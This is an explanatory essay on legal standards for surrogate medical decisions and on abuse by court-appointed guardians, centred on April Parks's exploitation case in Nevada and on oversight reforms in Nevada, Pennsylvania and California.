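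Most people fall into the middle column, since they have said something but not much. Johnson and Cerminara complain that courts claim to apply substituted judgment to these patients while demanding the precision of an instruction. Robert Wendland, a Californian, was left minimally conscious by an accident. Days before it, while discussing her father's slow death, he had told his wife to let him go if it ever came to that. After the accident, he repeatedly pulled out his feeding tube. A judge had a "strong suspicion" that he would have wanted to die, but kept the tube in because Wendland had not described his exact condition in advance, which hardly anybody does. A state can reasonably choose to err on the side of life, but it should then admit that it is applying a presumption in favour of treatment and not looking for the patient's choice.

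### Best interests in England

England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 has a single standard, best interests, but defines it to include much of substituted judgment. The decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would have influenced their decision, and anything else they would have taken into account. The Act does not rank these factors. A valid advance refusal of treatment is binding, but a refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be specific, written, signed and witnessed.

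Without a ranking, much depends on the judge. In *W v M* (2011), relatives of a minimally conscious woman testified that she had often said she would not want to live in complete dependence. Her carers thought she was in pain or discomfort perhaps a quarter of the time. The judge kept her feeding tube in place, partly because she had never considered tube feeding in a minimally conscious state. Critics have widely attacked the decision, which closely resembles the one in Wendland's case. English judges have since given past wishes more weight. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court said the test should look at matters from the patient's point of view. In 2016 a judge allowed doctors to stop feeding Paul Briggs, a minimally conscious police officer, because he was satisfied that Briggs would have refused.

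The English test suits Saikewicz better than the Massachusetts one. His fear of a needle is a present feeling, which counts whether or not he ever had capacity, so the court doesn't have to imagine him as a different man. The English test protects Brother Fox less than New York law did, because he never put his refusal in writing and a judge could in principle decide that other considerations outweighed it.

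### What guardians are told

These rulings concern dying patients, but guardians spend most of their time on housing, money and daily care, where the law has often given them no standard. Whitton and Frolik (2012), in *Surrogate Decision-Making Standards for Guardians*, read the main adult guardianship statutes of the fifty states, the District of Columbia and the U.S. Virgin Islands. Twenty-eight contained no general standard for decisions, six mentioned only best interest, and eighteen, by a generous count, had some language about the person's wishes or values.

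Fourteen of those eighteen also mentioned best interest, often without explaining how to combine the two. A 1997 model law, which Colorado and four other jurisdictions had adopted, required guardians to consider the person's desires and values and also to act "at all times" in the person's best interest. Under that rule, the guardian of Margaret, the widow who had sworn never to leave her house, would have had to consider her wish to stay but could have broken the law by following it. *The UPC Substituted Judgment/Best Interest Standard for Guardian Decisions* (Frolik and Whitton, 2012) traces part of the problem to a change in drafting. Early versions required guardians to "otherwise" act in the person's best interest, which implies that wishes come first. Four states kept that word, while Illinois and the District of Columbia ranked the standards explicitly. The 2017 model law adopted the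 ranking that Maine now uses.

A statute is only one influence on a guardian. Whitton and Frolik note that a surrogate may be more willing to prolong life if told that 30 percent of similar patients recover than if told that 70 percent never regain consciousness. They also cite Karen Hirschman and colleagues, who interviewed relatives of people with advanced dementia and found that they felt torn between the person their relative had been and the person in front of them.

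### What the imagined person is like

According to *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making*, most objections to substituted judgment concern the difficulty of finding out what the patient would have decided. For Saikewicz there was arguably nothing to find out. If we imagine him with ordinary understanding, he would know why chemotherapy hurt, which removes the main reason against it, but without that understanding he cannot decide. The Massachusetts formula avoids this problem by having a competent Saikewicz choose for the real one, much as someone might leave instructions for a period of delirium. This is coherent, but the competent Saikewicz, who presumably would not have spent fifty years in institutions, needs an attitude to risk, suffering and death. The real man had never formed one, so whoever imagines the competent Saikewicz has to supply the values.

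The Massachusetts judges quoted one answer from the law professor John Robertson, who proposed assuming that the patient has the preferences a reasonable person in the same situation would have. This is workable, but it is the same as the best interests standard.

For people who once had capacity, a subtler problem is how much their hypothetical choice should count. *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025) discusses Daniel Brudney's argument about two Jehovah's Witnesses who would both refuse a transfusion. One has been devout for decades. The other converted recently, isn't especially observant and has belonged to several religions. Brudney thinks the first refusal should nearly settle the matter and the second should not, because a hypothetical choice has moral weight only to the extent that it expresses values the patient held steadily,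 had thought about, was committed to and could fit with the rest of their life. Fox, who had spent 66 years in his order, easily meets this standard. For many other patients it will be hard to tell, and a surrogate who grades the sincerity of someone's religion could do a lot of damage.

### Margo's earlier values

Even values that a person held steadily may no longer suit the person whose care they now guide. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Love and Liberalism in Surrogate Decision Making* (2024) points out that someone with late-stage dementia will not recover to thank anyone for honouring their old wishes, and that many philosophers doubt they are still the same person.

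Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, gave the best-known defence of following a person's earlier wishes in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He discussed the real case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he knew. She enjoyed peanut-butter sandwiches, painted much the same picture every day and turned the pages of mystery novels in no particular order. Dworkin imagined that years before, Margo had signed a document refusing lifesaving treatment if she ever developed dementia, and asked what her doctors should do if she now caught pneumonia.

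Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, which concern how life feels, from critical interests, which concern making one's life as a whole a success by one's own standards, for example by being a loyal friend or dying with dignity. Margo's life felt good, and she could no longer form critical interests. But Dworkin argued that the ones she had already formed survived, just as a parent's interest in her children's welfare survives her falling unconscious. In his view, both her autonomy and her best interests, properly understood, favoured letting her die.

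Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, answered in 1995 that many people don't live by a plan for their whole life, and would give more weight to later pleasures than Dworkin did. She added that people sign such documents knowing little about what dementia will be like for them, and that Margo could no longer change her mind as a competent patient can. Dresser also thought the state had good reason to protect a conscious person who was enjoying life, whatever an earlier document said. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska later challenged a premise of Dworkin's argument. She argued that many people in the earlier stages of dementia can still value things, not merely want them, even after they have lost track of their life story, so their present choices keep some authority.

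The disagreement between Dworkin and Dresser depends mainly on whether something can be bad for Margo when she can no longer care about it, and it probably can. Feeding ham to a lifelong vegetarian who has forgotten her principles seems to wrong her slightly, however much she enjoys it. Dworkin's argument is strong enough to justify refusing her the ham, since she loses only a sandwich. But Dresser has the better case on Margo's pneumonia, because withholding antibiotics would take from her everything she still has.

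### How often relatives guess right

To test how accurately surrogates predict a patient's wishes, researchers usually describe a situation, such as a coma with a slight chance of recovery, and ask the patient whether he would want a ventilator. In another room, a surrogate, such as his wife, predicts his answer. David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled sixteen of these studies in 2006, covering 2,595 pairs and nearly 20,000 predictions. Surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those the law would have assigned, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

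Random guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question. William Smucker and colleagues found in 2000 that predicting whatever most elderly people want was about as accurate as asking the patient's chosen surrogate. This finding is a difficulty for the Massachusetts judges' view that what most people would choose cannot settle an individual's choice. It is also why some researchers now want software to make the prediction. Surrogates often project their own wishes onto the patient. In a 2001 study by Angela Fagerlin and colleagues, surrogates' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the patient's. Many also overestimate how much treatment the patient wants, though studies differ on this.

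Efforts to prepare surrogates have had mixed results. In a 2001 study, Peter Ditto and colleagues randomly assigned 401 elderly outpatients and their surrogates to complete advance directives, with or without a discussion, or to do neither. None of the directives or discussions improved the surrogates' accuracy. In a 2015 trial by Mi-Kyung Song and colleagues, 210 dialysis patients and their surrogates received either usual care or structured conversations about the patient's illness and values. The pairs who had the conversations were more likely to agree on the goals of care. In 2016 Karen Harrison Dening and colleagues found only low to moderate agreement between sixty people with early dementia and their family carers.

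A surrogate's score of 68 percent is better than it sounds, because patients also change their minds. Catherine Auriemma and colleagues reviewed studies that asked people about end-of-life care more than once and found that a substantial minority of answers changed, so a patient's own earlier answers would not perfectly predict their later ones either. *When Life Imitates Art* (2014) objects to the whole design of studies that score surrogates, likening it to *The Newlywed Game*, a television quiz in which spouses guessed each other's answers. These studies assume that a surrogate's job is to reproduce the patient's answer, so they reveal little about how families actually decide at the hospital bedside.

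David Wendler and Annette Rid reviewed forty studies in 2011 and found that making decisions for patients also caused at least a third of surrogates stress, guilt or doubt, which usually lasted months and sometimes years. Knowing what the patient wanted tended to make deciding easier. Clear instructions may therefore be worth leaving for the family's sake, even if they do little to make surrogates' decisions more accurate.

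Many patients care more about who decides for them than about whether that person guesses their wishes correctly. In the 1990s, Christina Puchalski and colleagues asked seriously ill and elderly hospital patients how decisions about resuscitation should be made if they lost capacity. Seventy-eight percent of the seriously ill and 71 percent of the elderly wanted their family and doctor to decide, even if this went against their own stated preference. Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues had found less agreement among 150 dialysis patients in 1992. About a third would give their surrogate complete freedom to override an advance directive, while 39 percent would give no freedom to do so.

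Some of this trust may rest on a mistake, since people tend to assume that their relatives know what they want. But a man who says "let my wife decide" has made his own choice, and his wife honours it even if she picks a treatment he would have declined. This defence applies to a wife or friend whom the patient trusted, but not to a court-appointed professional guardian whom the patient has never met.

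## April Parks and the incentives of guardians

Rudy and Rennie North had never met April Parks when she became their guardian. Parks owned A Private Professional Guardian, a business in southern Nevada, and usually made decisions for 50 to 100 people at a time. In 2018 she took a plea deal in what prosecutors called the biggest elder-exploitation case in the state's history. Much of the public account comes from court records, local reporters and Rachel Aviv's *How the Elderly Lose Their Rights*, a 2017 New Yorker article.

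### How the Norths got a guardian

The Norths were in their seventies, had a few hours of help each day, and lived ten miles from their daughter. On Labor Day weekend in 2013, April Parks knocked on their door and told them that a court order allowed her to move them to an assisted-living home. She said she would call the police if they refused, so they went. *Abuse of Power* (Collins, 2018), a senator's opening statement at a hearing, describes how their daughter contacted the local hospitals and the landlord to find them. Four days later she found a note on the front door that gave Parks as the emergency contact.

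Ordinarily, a Nevada court mailed notice to the person and close relatives twenty days before a guardianship hearing, and whoever wanted the guardianship had to prove the need for it by clear and convincing evidence. Parks used an exception for emergencies, which let a judge hear only her side ("ex parte") and appoint her temporary guardian for ten days, a term the court could then extend. The Nevada Supreme Court's *August 17, 2015, Meeting Materials* (2015), from a commission on guardianship, quote a judge from another county who said that such requests often looked sufficient on paper but much less so at a full hearing.

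According to Aviv, the evidence about the Norths was one letter from a physician's assistant who had seen Rennie once and another from a doctor who described Rudy as confused and agitated. Nobody had tested their memory or reasoning. By the time anyone could object, the couple were in Boulder City and Parks controlled the money they would have needed for a lawyer.

In On the Media's radio interview *Elderly People, Stripped of Their Rights*, Aviv explained that Parks advertised to lawyers for the elderly and to rehabilitation centres, hoping in her own words to "generate client leads". A social worker at such a centre might have a patient who argued with staff, skipped his pills or did not pay his bills. Once he had a guardian, the staff could deal with one cooperative person who signed the forms. The lawyer who filed the petition earned a fee. Someone recovering from surgery can easily look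 incapable, so these people could be honest and still seek a guardian for him, but they gained nothing by asking whether he would be fine in a month.

According to Buckley (2018), in *Written Testimony of Barbara E. Buckley, Esq*, court papers often disparaged objecting relatives without credible evidence, and guardians used the protected person's own money to fight them in court. Buckley, who ran the legal aid centre in Las Vegas, adds that the protected person was often the only party without a lawyer.

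The Norths' guardianship lasted between eighteen months and two years, depending on the account. The court suspended Parks in 2015, after local news reports. By then most of the couple's money was gone, Aviv said in another radio discussion, KNPR's *Guardianship System In Nevada Under Scrutiny* (2017).

### Fees and houses

Nevada law allowed guardians "reasonable compensation", subject to court approval and based on what similar services cost other people. Parks charged $170 an hour for chores such as opening the mail. *Questions surround professional guardian who left Nevada* (Las Vegas Review-Journal, 2016) reports that two lawyers, Adam and Homa Woodrum, examined 39 of her cases for the county's public guardian and found that she often billed twice for the same service on the same day. In Norman Weinstock's case they counted more than $23,000 in double billing. Weinstock told a judge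 that in six years she had bought him one pair of sneakers, two pairs of slippers and some clothes that did not fit. By then a court had found him competent to make his own personal decisions again.

Inessa Sanborn, who was ninety, paid more than $11,000 in fees. She taped her shoes together because, according to the Woodrums, Parks would not buy her new ones. Adam Woodrum noticed that Parks left only a few hundred dollars in each client's account, whatever the size of the estate.

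James Weiskopf, a police lieutenant, told county commissioners in 2015 that he had received complaints about private guardians selling property to cover their fees. As an estate shrank, the guardians would ask the court for permission to sell a car or a home, and use the proceeds to pay for more fees. The Las Vegas Sun (2015) also reported that a 93-year-old woman lost her house to foreclosure. Her daughter said that the guardian had charged excessive fees but left the homeowners' association dues unpaid.

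### Why the court did not notice

One judge and one hearing master handled every guardianship in a county with more than 8,000 protected people. Guardians had to file an inventory of the person's property within sixty days and a report every year. A Las Vegas lawyer told the commission that court staff crossed each inventory off a list without reviewing it, and that they could not have known which bank accounts were missing. The family might have known, but nobody was required to send them a copy of the inventory.

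Guardians failed to file many annual reports. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Courts, lawmakers working on protection for weakest citizens* describes one woman whose guardians filed none in five years without the court noticing. A bank investigator caught one of those guardians, Patience Bristol, who went to prison for stealing at least $200,000 from four people.

Police regarded overcharging as the court's business. Terry Williams, who had found a pattern of secret petitions in the court's files, says officers told her in 2006 that it was "not a police matter". The guardian could also usually produce a judge's signature. Homa Woodrum told KNPR that Parks got the court to approve excessive fees for herself and her friends, which made the bills look legitimate to anyone who checked later.

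### The charges

In 2015 Nevada's legislature required professional guardians to have a licence. Parks said this would make her business too hard to run. She began resigning from 58 cases that December, moved to Pennsylvania and filed for bankruptcy, which halted the Woodrums' efforts to recover her clients' money.

A grand jury indicted April Parks on 212 counts in March 2017. The indictment put the losses at roughly $559,000 from 150 people between 2011 and 2016, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Grand jury indicts Nevada guardian on more than 200 charges*. Only $1,300 of this came from the Norths, because the charges mostly concerned false billing, such as charging for two hours after a fifteen-minute visit. A court order had authorised Parks to move the couple out of their home and charge them for it, so the worst of what happened to them was hardly a matter for prosecutors.

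Parks entered an Alford plea in November 2018. Such a plea admits only that prosecutors could prove their case, according to Boulder City Review's *Ex-guardian pleads guilty to exploitation, theft*. KTNV's *Four plead guilty in guardianship abuse case* (2018) lists two counts of elder exploitation, two of theft and one of perjury, and another count of exploitation in a second case about an elderly couple. Her office manager, husband and lawyer also took plea deals.

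In January 2019, Judge Tierra Jones sentenced Parks to 16 to 40 years in prison. Parks's husband got 2 to 5 years and her office manager got 7 to 18. Parks also had to pay almost $560,000 in restitution, according to the Las Vegas Sun. She said her heart had always been in the right place. Jones asked how it was not harm when people were taping their shoes and had "nothing to eat", according to KTNV's *Disgraced former Nevada guardian sentenced to serve up to 40 years*.

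### Professionals, public guardians and relatives

Parks broke the law, but the usual ways of paying professional guardians create a conflict of interest even for honest ones. A guardian who charges by the hour earns more by doing more. Homa Woodrum said that some Nevada guardians visited clients frequently because each visit raised the fee. Good guardians also visit often, so it is hard to tell from the bills which guardians are visiting for the fee.

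Some other states set a flat fee that varies with the value of the estate, according to a memo among the Nevada Supreme Court commission's papers. A flat fee removes the reason to pad hours, but it rewards a guardian for taking on many clients and doing little for each. If the fee rises with the estate, the guardian also earns more by not spending money on the person. Under any formula, a guardian may hire a lawyer, care manager or estate agent who is a relative, a business partner or a source of new clients.

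A public guardian is a government office that mostly serves people with little money and no suitable relative. Its staff draw salaries, so they gain nothing by overbilling, but they have little time for each person. In 2015 Clark County's office had six employees for about 300 cases. If each employee worked 1,800 hours a year and did nothing else, each protected person would get 36 hours a year, or about 40 minutes a week, for everything from hospital decisions to tax returns. A guardian with so little time has a reason to prefer a nursing home, which needs less attention than a flat with a rota of carers. Jon Norheim, the hearing master, said the county needed private guardians only because it underfunded the public one.

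In Clark County, as elsewhere, most guardians are relatives or friends. They usually know what the person likes, and many are unpaid. But a daughter who will inherit her mother's money will receive less if she spends more of it on her mother's care. A son who lives in his father's house may resist selling it to pay for a better nursing home, and some relatives live on the person's pension.

Companions can have similar conflicts. Richard Black told the commission about his father-in-law, who had paid a woman room and board for eleven years before a court made her his guardian. She remained his guardian after a grand jury indicted her for exploiting him. Homa Woodrum, whose practice was mainly exploitation cases, said that many involved relatives who had emptied someone's accounts before any guardianship began. She thought a quick temporary guardianship, the emergency procedure that Parks abused,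 could sometimes save what was left.

### Margaret's estate

The case of Margaret, the invented widow with dementia who asks every day to move into her daughter's spare room, can illustrate these conflicts. Suppose she has $200,000 in savings, a house worth $300,000 and a pension of $24,000 a year. A hospital refers her to an honest professional guardian who charges $170 an hour, the same rate as Parks. The guardian moves her to the nursing home, sells the house, and opposes her daughter's request to take over as guardian.

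| Decision | Cost in the first year | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Petition for guardianship | $6,000 | The guardian's lawyer |
| Mail, bills and visits, 15 hours a month | $30,600 | The guardian |
| Opposing the daughter in court | $18,000 | The lawyer, and the guardian, who keeps the client |
| Nursing home | $96,000 | The home, which may refer other clients |
| Selling the house | $25,400 | The estate agent ($18,000), a clearance firm ($4,000) and the guardian ($3,400 for 20 hours' work) |

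The total is $176,000, of which $80,000 went to people who do not feed or wash Margaret. Counting her pension income, she has $348,000 left.

The guardian could defend every decision in the table. An empty house costs money to insure and heat, and the daughter may not be able to cope with a mother who falls at night. But the guardian profits from most of them, and so do people who may send her more work. The sale matters most because it turns a $300,000 house, which she could not easily pay herself from, into money in an account she controls.

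In later years, with no lawsuit and nothing to sell, the nursing home and the guardian together cost $102,600 a year more than Margaret's pension. Her money lasts a little under three and a half years, but would last almost five without the guardian's fees. A dishonest guardian who billed twice for ten hours of paperwork a month would take another $20,400 a year, and only that double billing would interest a prosecutor.

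Suppose the court appoints the daughter instead. She charges nothing and moves Margaret into the spare room. Margaret pays $36,000 for daytime help, $8,000 for the upkeep of her empty house and $6,000 for the petition. She ends the year with $474,000 and has what she asked for. But Margaret fell four times last winter, and a night carer would cost another $60,000 a year, which would come out of the money the daughter expects to inherit. The daughter might sincerely decide that her mother sleeps well enough not to need one.

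A public guardian would gain nothing from any of these choices. But Margaret would probably get one only after her money had run out, when most of the choices would no longer be available.

### Rebecca Fierle's do-not-resuscitate orders

Guardians can also do serious harm without stealing anything. Steven Stryker, who was 75, died in a Tampa hospital in May 2019. His guardian, Rebecca Fierle of Orlando, had signed a do-not-resuscitate order, an instruction not to try to restart a patient's heart or breathing. Investigators from the Okaloosa County clerk's office reported that Stryker had said he wanted to live and that his daughter wanted the order withdrawn. Fierle refused, saying that the quality of his life mattered rather than its length.

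An Orange County judge found that Fierle had signed such orders for other clients without permission from their families or the court, and removed her from nearly a hundred cases. Prosecutors charged her in 2020 with abusing and neglecting Stryker. In 2022 a jury could not agree on a verdict.

Hourly fees don't explain the order, because a guardian cannot keep billing a client who has died. Fierle had about 450 clients, far too many to know well, and she seems to have applied her own idea of when a life was worth prolonging. Any of the usual standards would have required her to start by finding out what Stryker wanted, and he was able to tell her. An audit of his bank statements would not have revealed any problem with the order. Auditors in Orange County did find that Fierle had a different conflict of interest, because she had received nearly $4 million over about a decade from a hospital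 chain whose patients became her clients.

### How common abuse is

In 1986 and 1987, Associated Press reporters read more than 2,200 guardianship files from courts in every state. Their series, *Guardians of the Elderly* (1987), reported that 44 percent of people facing guardianship had no lawyer, about three files in ten contained no medical evidence, and nearly half the files lacked at least one annual account. These figures measure poor paperwork. Presumably some of the guardians with missing accounts were stealing, and others were relatives who didn't know that accounts were required.

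The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published *Guardianships* in 2010. It collected hundreds of allegations of abuse, neglect and exploitation from 45 states and the District of Columbia, going back to 1990. It then examined 20 closed cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained a total of $5.4 million from 158 people. The courts had failed to screen the guardian properly in six of the cases and to supervise the guardian afterwards in twelve.

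The investigators also invented two applicants, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's Social Security number. Both met the certification requirements in the four states the investigators tried, including Nevada. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, the certifying organisation accepted fake identification and ran no background or credit check, though applicants had to pass a written test.

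The report found hundreds of allegations of abuse and did not establish how many were true, though Senator Collins told the 2018 hearing that it had found "hundreds of cases of abuse". The 20 cases cannot give a rate of abuse, because the investigators chose them for their proven wrongdoing. Dividing their 158 victims by the estimated 1.5 million American adults with guardians gives about one in 9,500, but this leaves out every victim in the cases the investigators did not select. The GAO's later report, *Elder Abuse* (2016), concluded that the extent of abuse by guardians was unknown, partly because many states could not say how many guardianships they had.

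Clark County could not say with much confidence how many adult guardianship cases it had open. The Nevada Supreme Court's *Final Report* (2016) gives 8,737 in May 2015 and 2,805 in September 2016, although about 65 new cases were still arriving each month. Thousands of people cannot have recovered in sixteen months, so the earlier figure probably included many files that the court should have closed, such as those of people who had died. Parks's 150 alleged victims amount to 1.7 percent of the first figure and 5.3 percent of the second. Neither percentage is a rate of abuse, because the victims accumulated over five years and each caseload figure is for a single day.

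Audits provide more direct evidence. Between March and November 2018, Nevada judges ordered a new state office to audit 50 estates worth more than $21 million in total. Several guardians repaid money, but Buckley attributes many of the problems to guardians who did not understand their duties. Judges often ordered these audits because something looked wrong, so the 50 estates were probably worse than average. Auditing randomly chosen estates would give a more accurate rate, at least for missing money.

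Guardians reply that most of them behave properly. Jared Shafer, a private guardian who was the subject of complaints, told the commission that the people protesting were the ten percent who "didn't get what they wanted", and that relatives were a greater danger than guardians. He had an interest in saying so, but David Hardy, a judge who had reformed guardianship in the county around Reno, also thought that only a "small percentage" of guardians served themselves. Even Richard Black, who said his family had spent over $700,000 on their fight, told the commission that most guardians, judges and lawyers were good people.

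Most guardians are probably honest, but that is less reassuring for the people they represent, because one dishonest guardian can have many wards. If 49 relatives in a county each looked after one person and one dishonest professional looked after a hundred, 98 percent of guardians would be honest, but two-thirds of protected people would have the dishonest one. No real county is likely to be that lopsided, but Parks alone had become guardian to more than 400 people in about twelve years.

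## Court checks on guardians in Nevada and other states

Nevada already required most of the paperwork that should have exposed April Parks. Its reforms after 2015 mainly added people to review that paperwork and lawyers to represent the adults in guardianship cases.

Nevada's Supreme Court set up a commission in June 2015. It had 27 members and followed a newspaper series on Clark County, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Nevada high court panel calls for guardianship system reforms* (2016). The commission met fifteen times and heard more than nine hours of public comment. A judge's internal review found that fewer than half of Clark County's cases complied with state law and that most adults lost their rights without a lawyer (Lochhead, 2016). Most of the failures to comply came from relatives who did not know they had to file annual reports.

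Some changes came without legislation. In April 2016 the attorney general, the sheriff and the district attorney announced a joint team to investigate and prosecute guardianship cases, which police had long treated as matters for the court. That July the Nevada Supreme Court ruled that the ordinary rules of evidence apply to guardianship. A lawyer at a full hearing could therefore object to letters like the two that had been enough to have the Norths removed from their home.

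The main statutes followed in 2017. Courts had previously appointed a lawyer only for people who asked for one and could not afford one, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Nevada Sup. Ct. Commission urges expansion of right to counsel for adult* (2016). Under the new law, a judge must appoint one as soon as someone files a petition, unless the adult has or wants their own. According to the American Bar Association's *State Adult Guardianship Summary* (2017), a legal-aid lawyer takes the case if one is available. Otherwise the adult pays if the estate can cover the cost, and if not, the court can use public money set aside for the purpose. A fee on documents filed with the county recorder helps fund the scheme.

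Other 2017 laws created a State Guardianship Compliance Office and a bill of rights for protected people, which includes the right to ask a court whether they still need a guardian, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Nevada Supreme Court appoints 20 to guardian commission* (2017). Judges can assign the office's investigators and auditors to a case.

### The checks in time order

The table lists the usual American checks in roughly the order a guardianship meets them. States differ, and few courts use all of them.

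| Check | What it can catch | What it misses | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background check | Past convictions, bad debts | A first offence | The applicant |
| Licence | Untrained or previously disciplined professionals | Relatives, who do not need one | The professional |
| Bond | Nothing in itself, but it repays stolen money | Harm that has no price | The protected person |
| Inventory | Property that later disappears | Property left off the list | The protected person |
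| Care plan and budget | A needless move, or spending that cannot last | A plan nobody follows | The protected person |
| Annual account | Odd or unexplained spending | False entries | The protected person |
| Audit | Entries without bank records or receipts | Neglect | The court or the state |
| Court visitor | Neglect, isolation, ignored wishes | Most theft | The county, or unpaid volunteers |
| Fee approval | Double billing, excessive rates | Unnecessary work | The protected person |
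| Complaint | Anything a relative or carer notices | People whom nobody visits | The state or county |
| Removal | Further harm by the same guardian | Losses already suffered | Often the protected person |
| Restoration of rights | A guardianship no longer needed | People who do not know they can ask | The person asking |

Checks are cheapest before a guardian is appointed, but many states neglect them. The Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Ensuring Trust* (2018), based on hearings and more than a hundred submissions, found that most states put few limits on who can become a guardian. Some states bar people with felony convictions but do not always check whether a candidate has one.

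Emergency appointments can bypass many of these checks. The Norths' daughter spent the first four days finding out who had taken her parents. Under a 2017 Idaho law, a judge can appoint a temporary guardian without notice only if serious harm would occur before notice could be given. The person who asked for the appointment must then give notice within 72 hours, and the court must hold a hearing within ten days if someone requests one. South Carolina requires the later hearing on a permanent guardian to proceed as if there had been no emergency appointment. Until 2017, Utah required a hearing within fourteen days of every emergency appointment, but it now requires one only if an interested person asks.

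A guardian's bond works like insurance for the protected person. A bonding company promises to repay losses up to a fixed sum and then seeks the money from the guardian. Margaret, the invented widow with dementia, has $200,000 in savings and a $300,000 house. A $200,000 bond covers the savings, but if her guardian sells the house, about $275,000 more becomes easy to steal, and the bond covers that money only if the judge raises the limit. A blocked account, from which the bank releases money only on a court order, avoids the bond premium but makes ordinary bills slower to pay. Nevada's commission wanted judges to give specific reasons whenever they required neither a bond nor a blocked account.

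The same commission proposed that courts be able to ask for a care plan and a budget at the start. Margaret's budget would show that paying for the nursing home and the professional guardian would use up her savings and the proceeds of her house in less than five years. A judge who saw this before the house was sold could ask about the daughter's spare room. Most later checks can only examine decisions the guardian has already made.

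An annual account lists the money that came in and went out, and an audit compares it with bank statements and receipts. Both can miss the dishonest version of Margaret's guardian, who bills twice for the same paperwork, because the extra money is listed as fees and matches the bank statement. To catch the double billing, somebody has to compare the time sheets line by line, as the Woodrums did with Parks's bills. Fee approval is meant to provide this check, but a judge who hears only from the guardian has little reason to look closely.

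Visitors find things that accounts cannot show, such as shoes held together with tape. A visitor would also hear Margaret ask to move in with her daughter, which no form would record. Visits are cheap where volunteers do the work. Utah trains volunteers to investigate cases for judges, and in Dauphin County, Pennsylvania, law students and their teachers take part in the visiting programme.

Complaints depend on someone being close enough to notice a problem. Nevada opened a hotline in March 2018, and its compliance office passes callers' concerns to the courts, according to NASGA (2021), a group that campaigns against guardianship abuse. But a guardian who controls the telephone and the visitors' list can keep a protected person from calling the hotline. This is one reason the commission wanted guardians to get a court order before cutting the person off from family or friends.

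The Senate committee found that courts rarely remove guardians. It also cited a survey in which 64 percent of courts had acted on misconduct by at least one guardian in the previous three years. Both findings can be true because a court with thousands of cases is included in the 64 percent even if it acted only once. A judge who removes a guardian must find a replacement, which may be harder than tolerating late reports.

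Ending a guardianship is harder still. Every state lets adults ask a court to restore their rights, but nobody knows how many succeed because hardly any courts keep track. The person asking usually has to pay for the case, often without control of any money, and may face a guardian who opposes the request. An adult under guardianship may also have lost the legal power to hire a lawyer to challenge it, as Dinerstein, Enix-Ross and colleagues discuss in a set of essays for Bloomberg Law.

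### Pennsylvania's tracking system

Pennsylvania has recorded every adult guardianship in one database since 2018. The Office of Elder Justice in the Courts' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports 20,666 active cases on 1 January 2026, with more than $2.3 billion under court supervision, or about $112,000 per case. There were 21,407 relatives and other lay guardians and only 348 professional guardians and agencies, although one professional may have many clients.

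Guardians file inventories and annual reports online. According to Dauphin County's *System Benefits*, the Guardianship Tracking System sends reminders, fills in parts of the next annual report from the last one, and alerts courts across the state to worrying behaviour by a guardian. The alerts close a gap that once let a guardian in trouble with one county's judge start again in another county.

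Courts used to rely on guardians to report their own arrests. In July 2025 they added a program that checks guardians against the state's court records every day. Guardians must give their date of birth, Social Security number and driving-licence number, and the program uses these to find criminal charges, civil suits, landlord disputes and protective orders. When it finds a match, it alerts every county where that guardian has an open case, and court staff decide what to do.

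The program would catch a guardian whom police in another county charged with stealing from an employer, but it would not have caught Parks while she was overcharging, because nobody had charged her with a crime. It also does not cover other states' courts or federal agencies. The Senate committee found that the Social Security Administration and state courts do not automatically tell each other when one of them discovers an abusive guardian.

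In December 2026 the courts and the state's Department of Aging announced a partnership on elder abuse. The Office of Elder Justice will be the main contact for local ageing agencies worried about a guardian, according to *State agencies partner to strengthen protections for older adults* (The Bradford Era, 2026). *The Truth About Training* (Kornicki, 2026) lists training courses, conferences, public workshops and a statewide team of specialists, all starting in 2027. Kornicki, a critic of guardianship, objects that the matching program has already identified "hundreds of guardians" involved in court matters, and says the state should be investigating what they did to the people in their care.

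She is right that the state should publish what happened after each alert. But the hundreds include guardians in disputes over a rented flat, so they are not all abusers. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that 1 percent of guardians in 20,666 cases are stealing, and that a screening program flags 80 percent of the thieves and 5 percent of the honest guardians. It would flag about 165 thieves and 1,023 honest people, so only about one alert in seven would be real. The program would make the search much easier, but a person would still have to check nearly 1,200 files, and the 41 thieves it missed would look as if they had been cleared.

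The training matters more than Kornicki suggests, at least for the court staff who read the reports. The six full-day sessions that the Office of Elder Justice held for them in 2025 introduced a statewide standard for reviewing reports, seven years after the database opened. Funding is a more serious worry. An award of about $2.1 million, most of it federal, helped pay for the database improvements and other projects, according to the Pennsylvania Legal Aid Network's *Pennsylvania Courts Hold Second Pennsylvania Guardianship Summit*. The three-year grant ended in August 2025, and the office obtained a one-year extension.

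### Licensing in California

In Pennsylvania, judges decide which professionals are fit to serve. A 2023 law also requires a person to obtain certification before taking on a third active case, though a judge can accept equivalent credentials, according to JD Supra's *Major Guardianship Reform in Pennsylvania Strengthens Due Process and Oversight*. California instead gives much of the job to the Professional Fiduciaries Bureau, a state agency that the legislature created in 2006 after a Los Angeles Times series on professional conservators. Professionals must pass an examination, complete training and submit fingerprints, and their licence fees pay for the bureau.

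The bureau can investigate a complaint and fine a professional, or suspend or revoke the licence. Only a judge can reverse a court-approved fee or remove a conservator from a case, so a family may need to complain to both the bureau and the court. The judge can act only in that case and may know nothing about the conservator's other clients. This division works only if the bureau and the court keep each other informed.

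California's 2006 reforms also required court investigators to visit protected people more often. Legislators later excused courts from the new duties until the state funded them.

### Audits and automated screening

In a systematic review in Texas, three state employees had checked more than 27,000 guardianship files in 27 counties by April 2018. They found that 43 percent did not comply with the reporting rules. They also regularly found unauthorised withdrawals, gifts to relatives and friends, and expenses without receipts. The Senate committee puts the project's cost at $250,000. If that covers all the work, each file cost about $9 to review.

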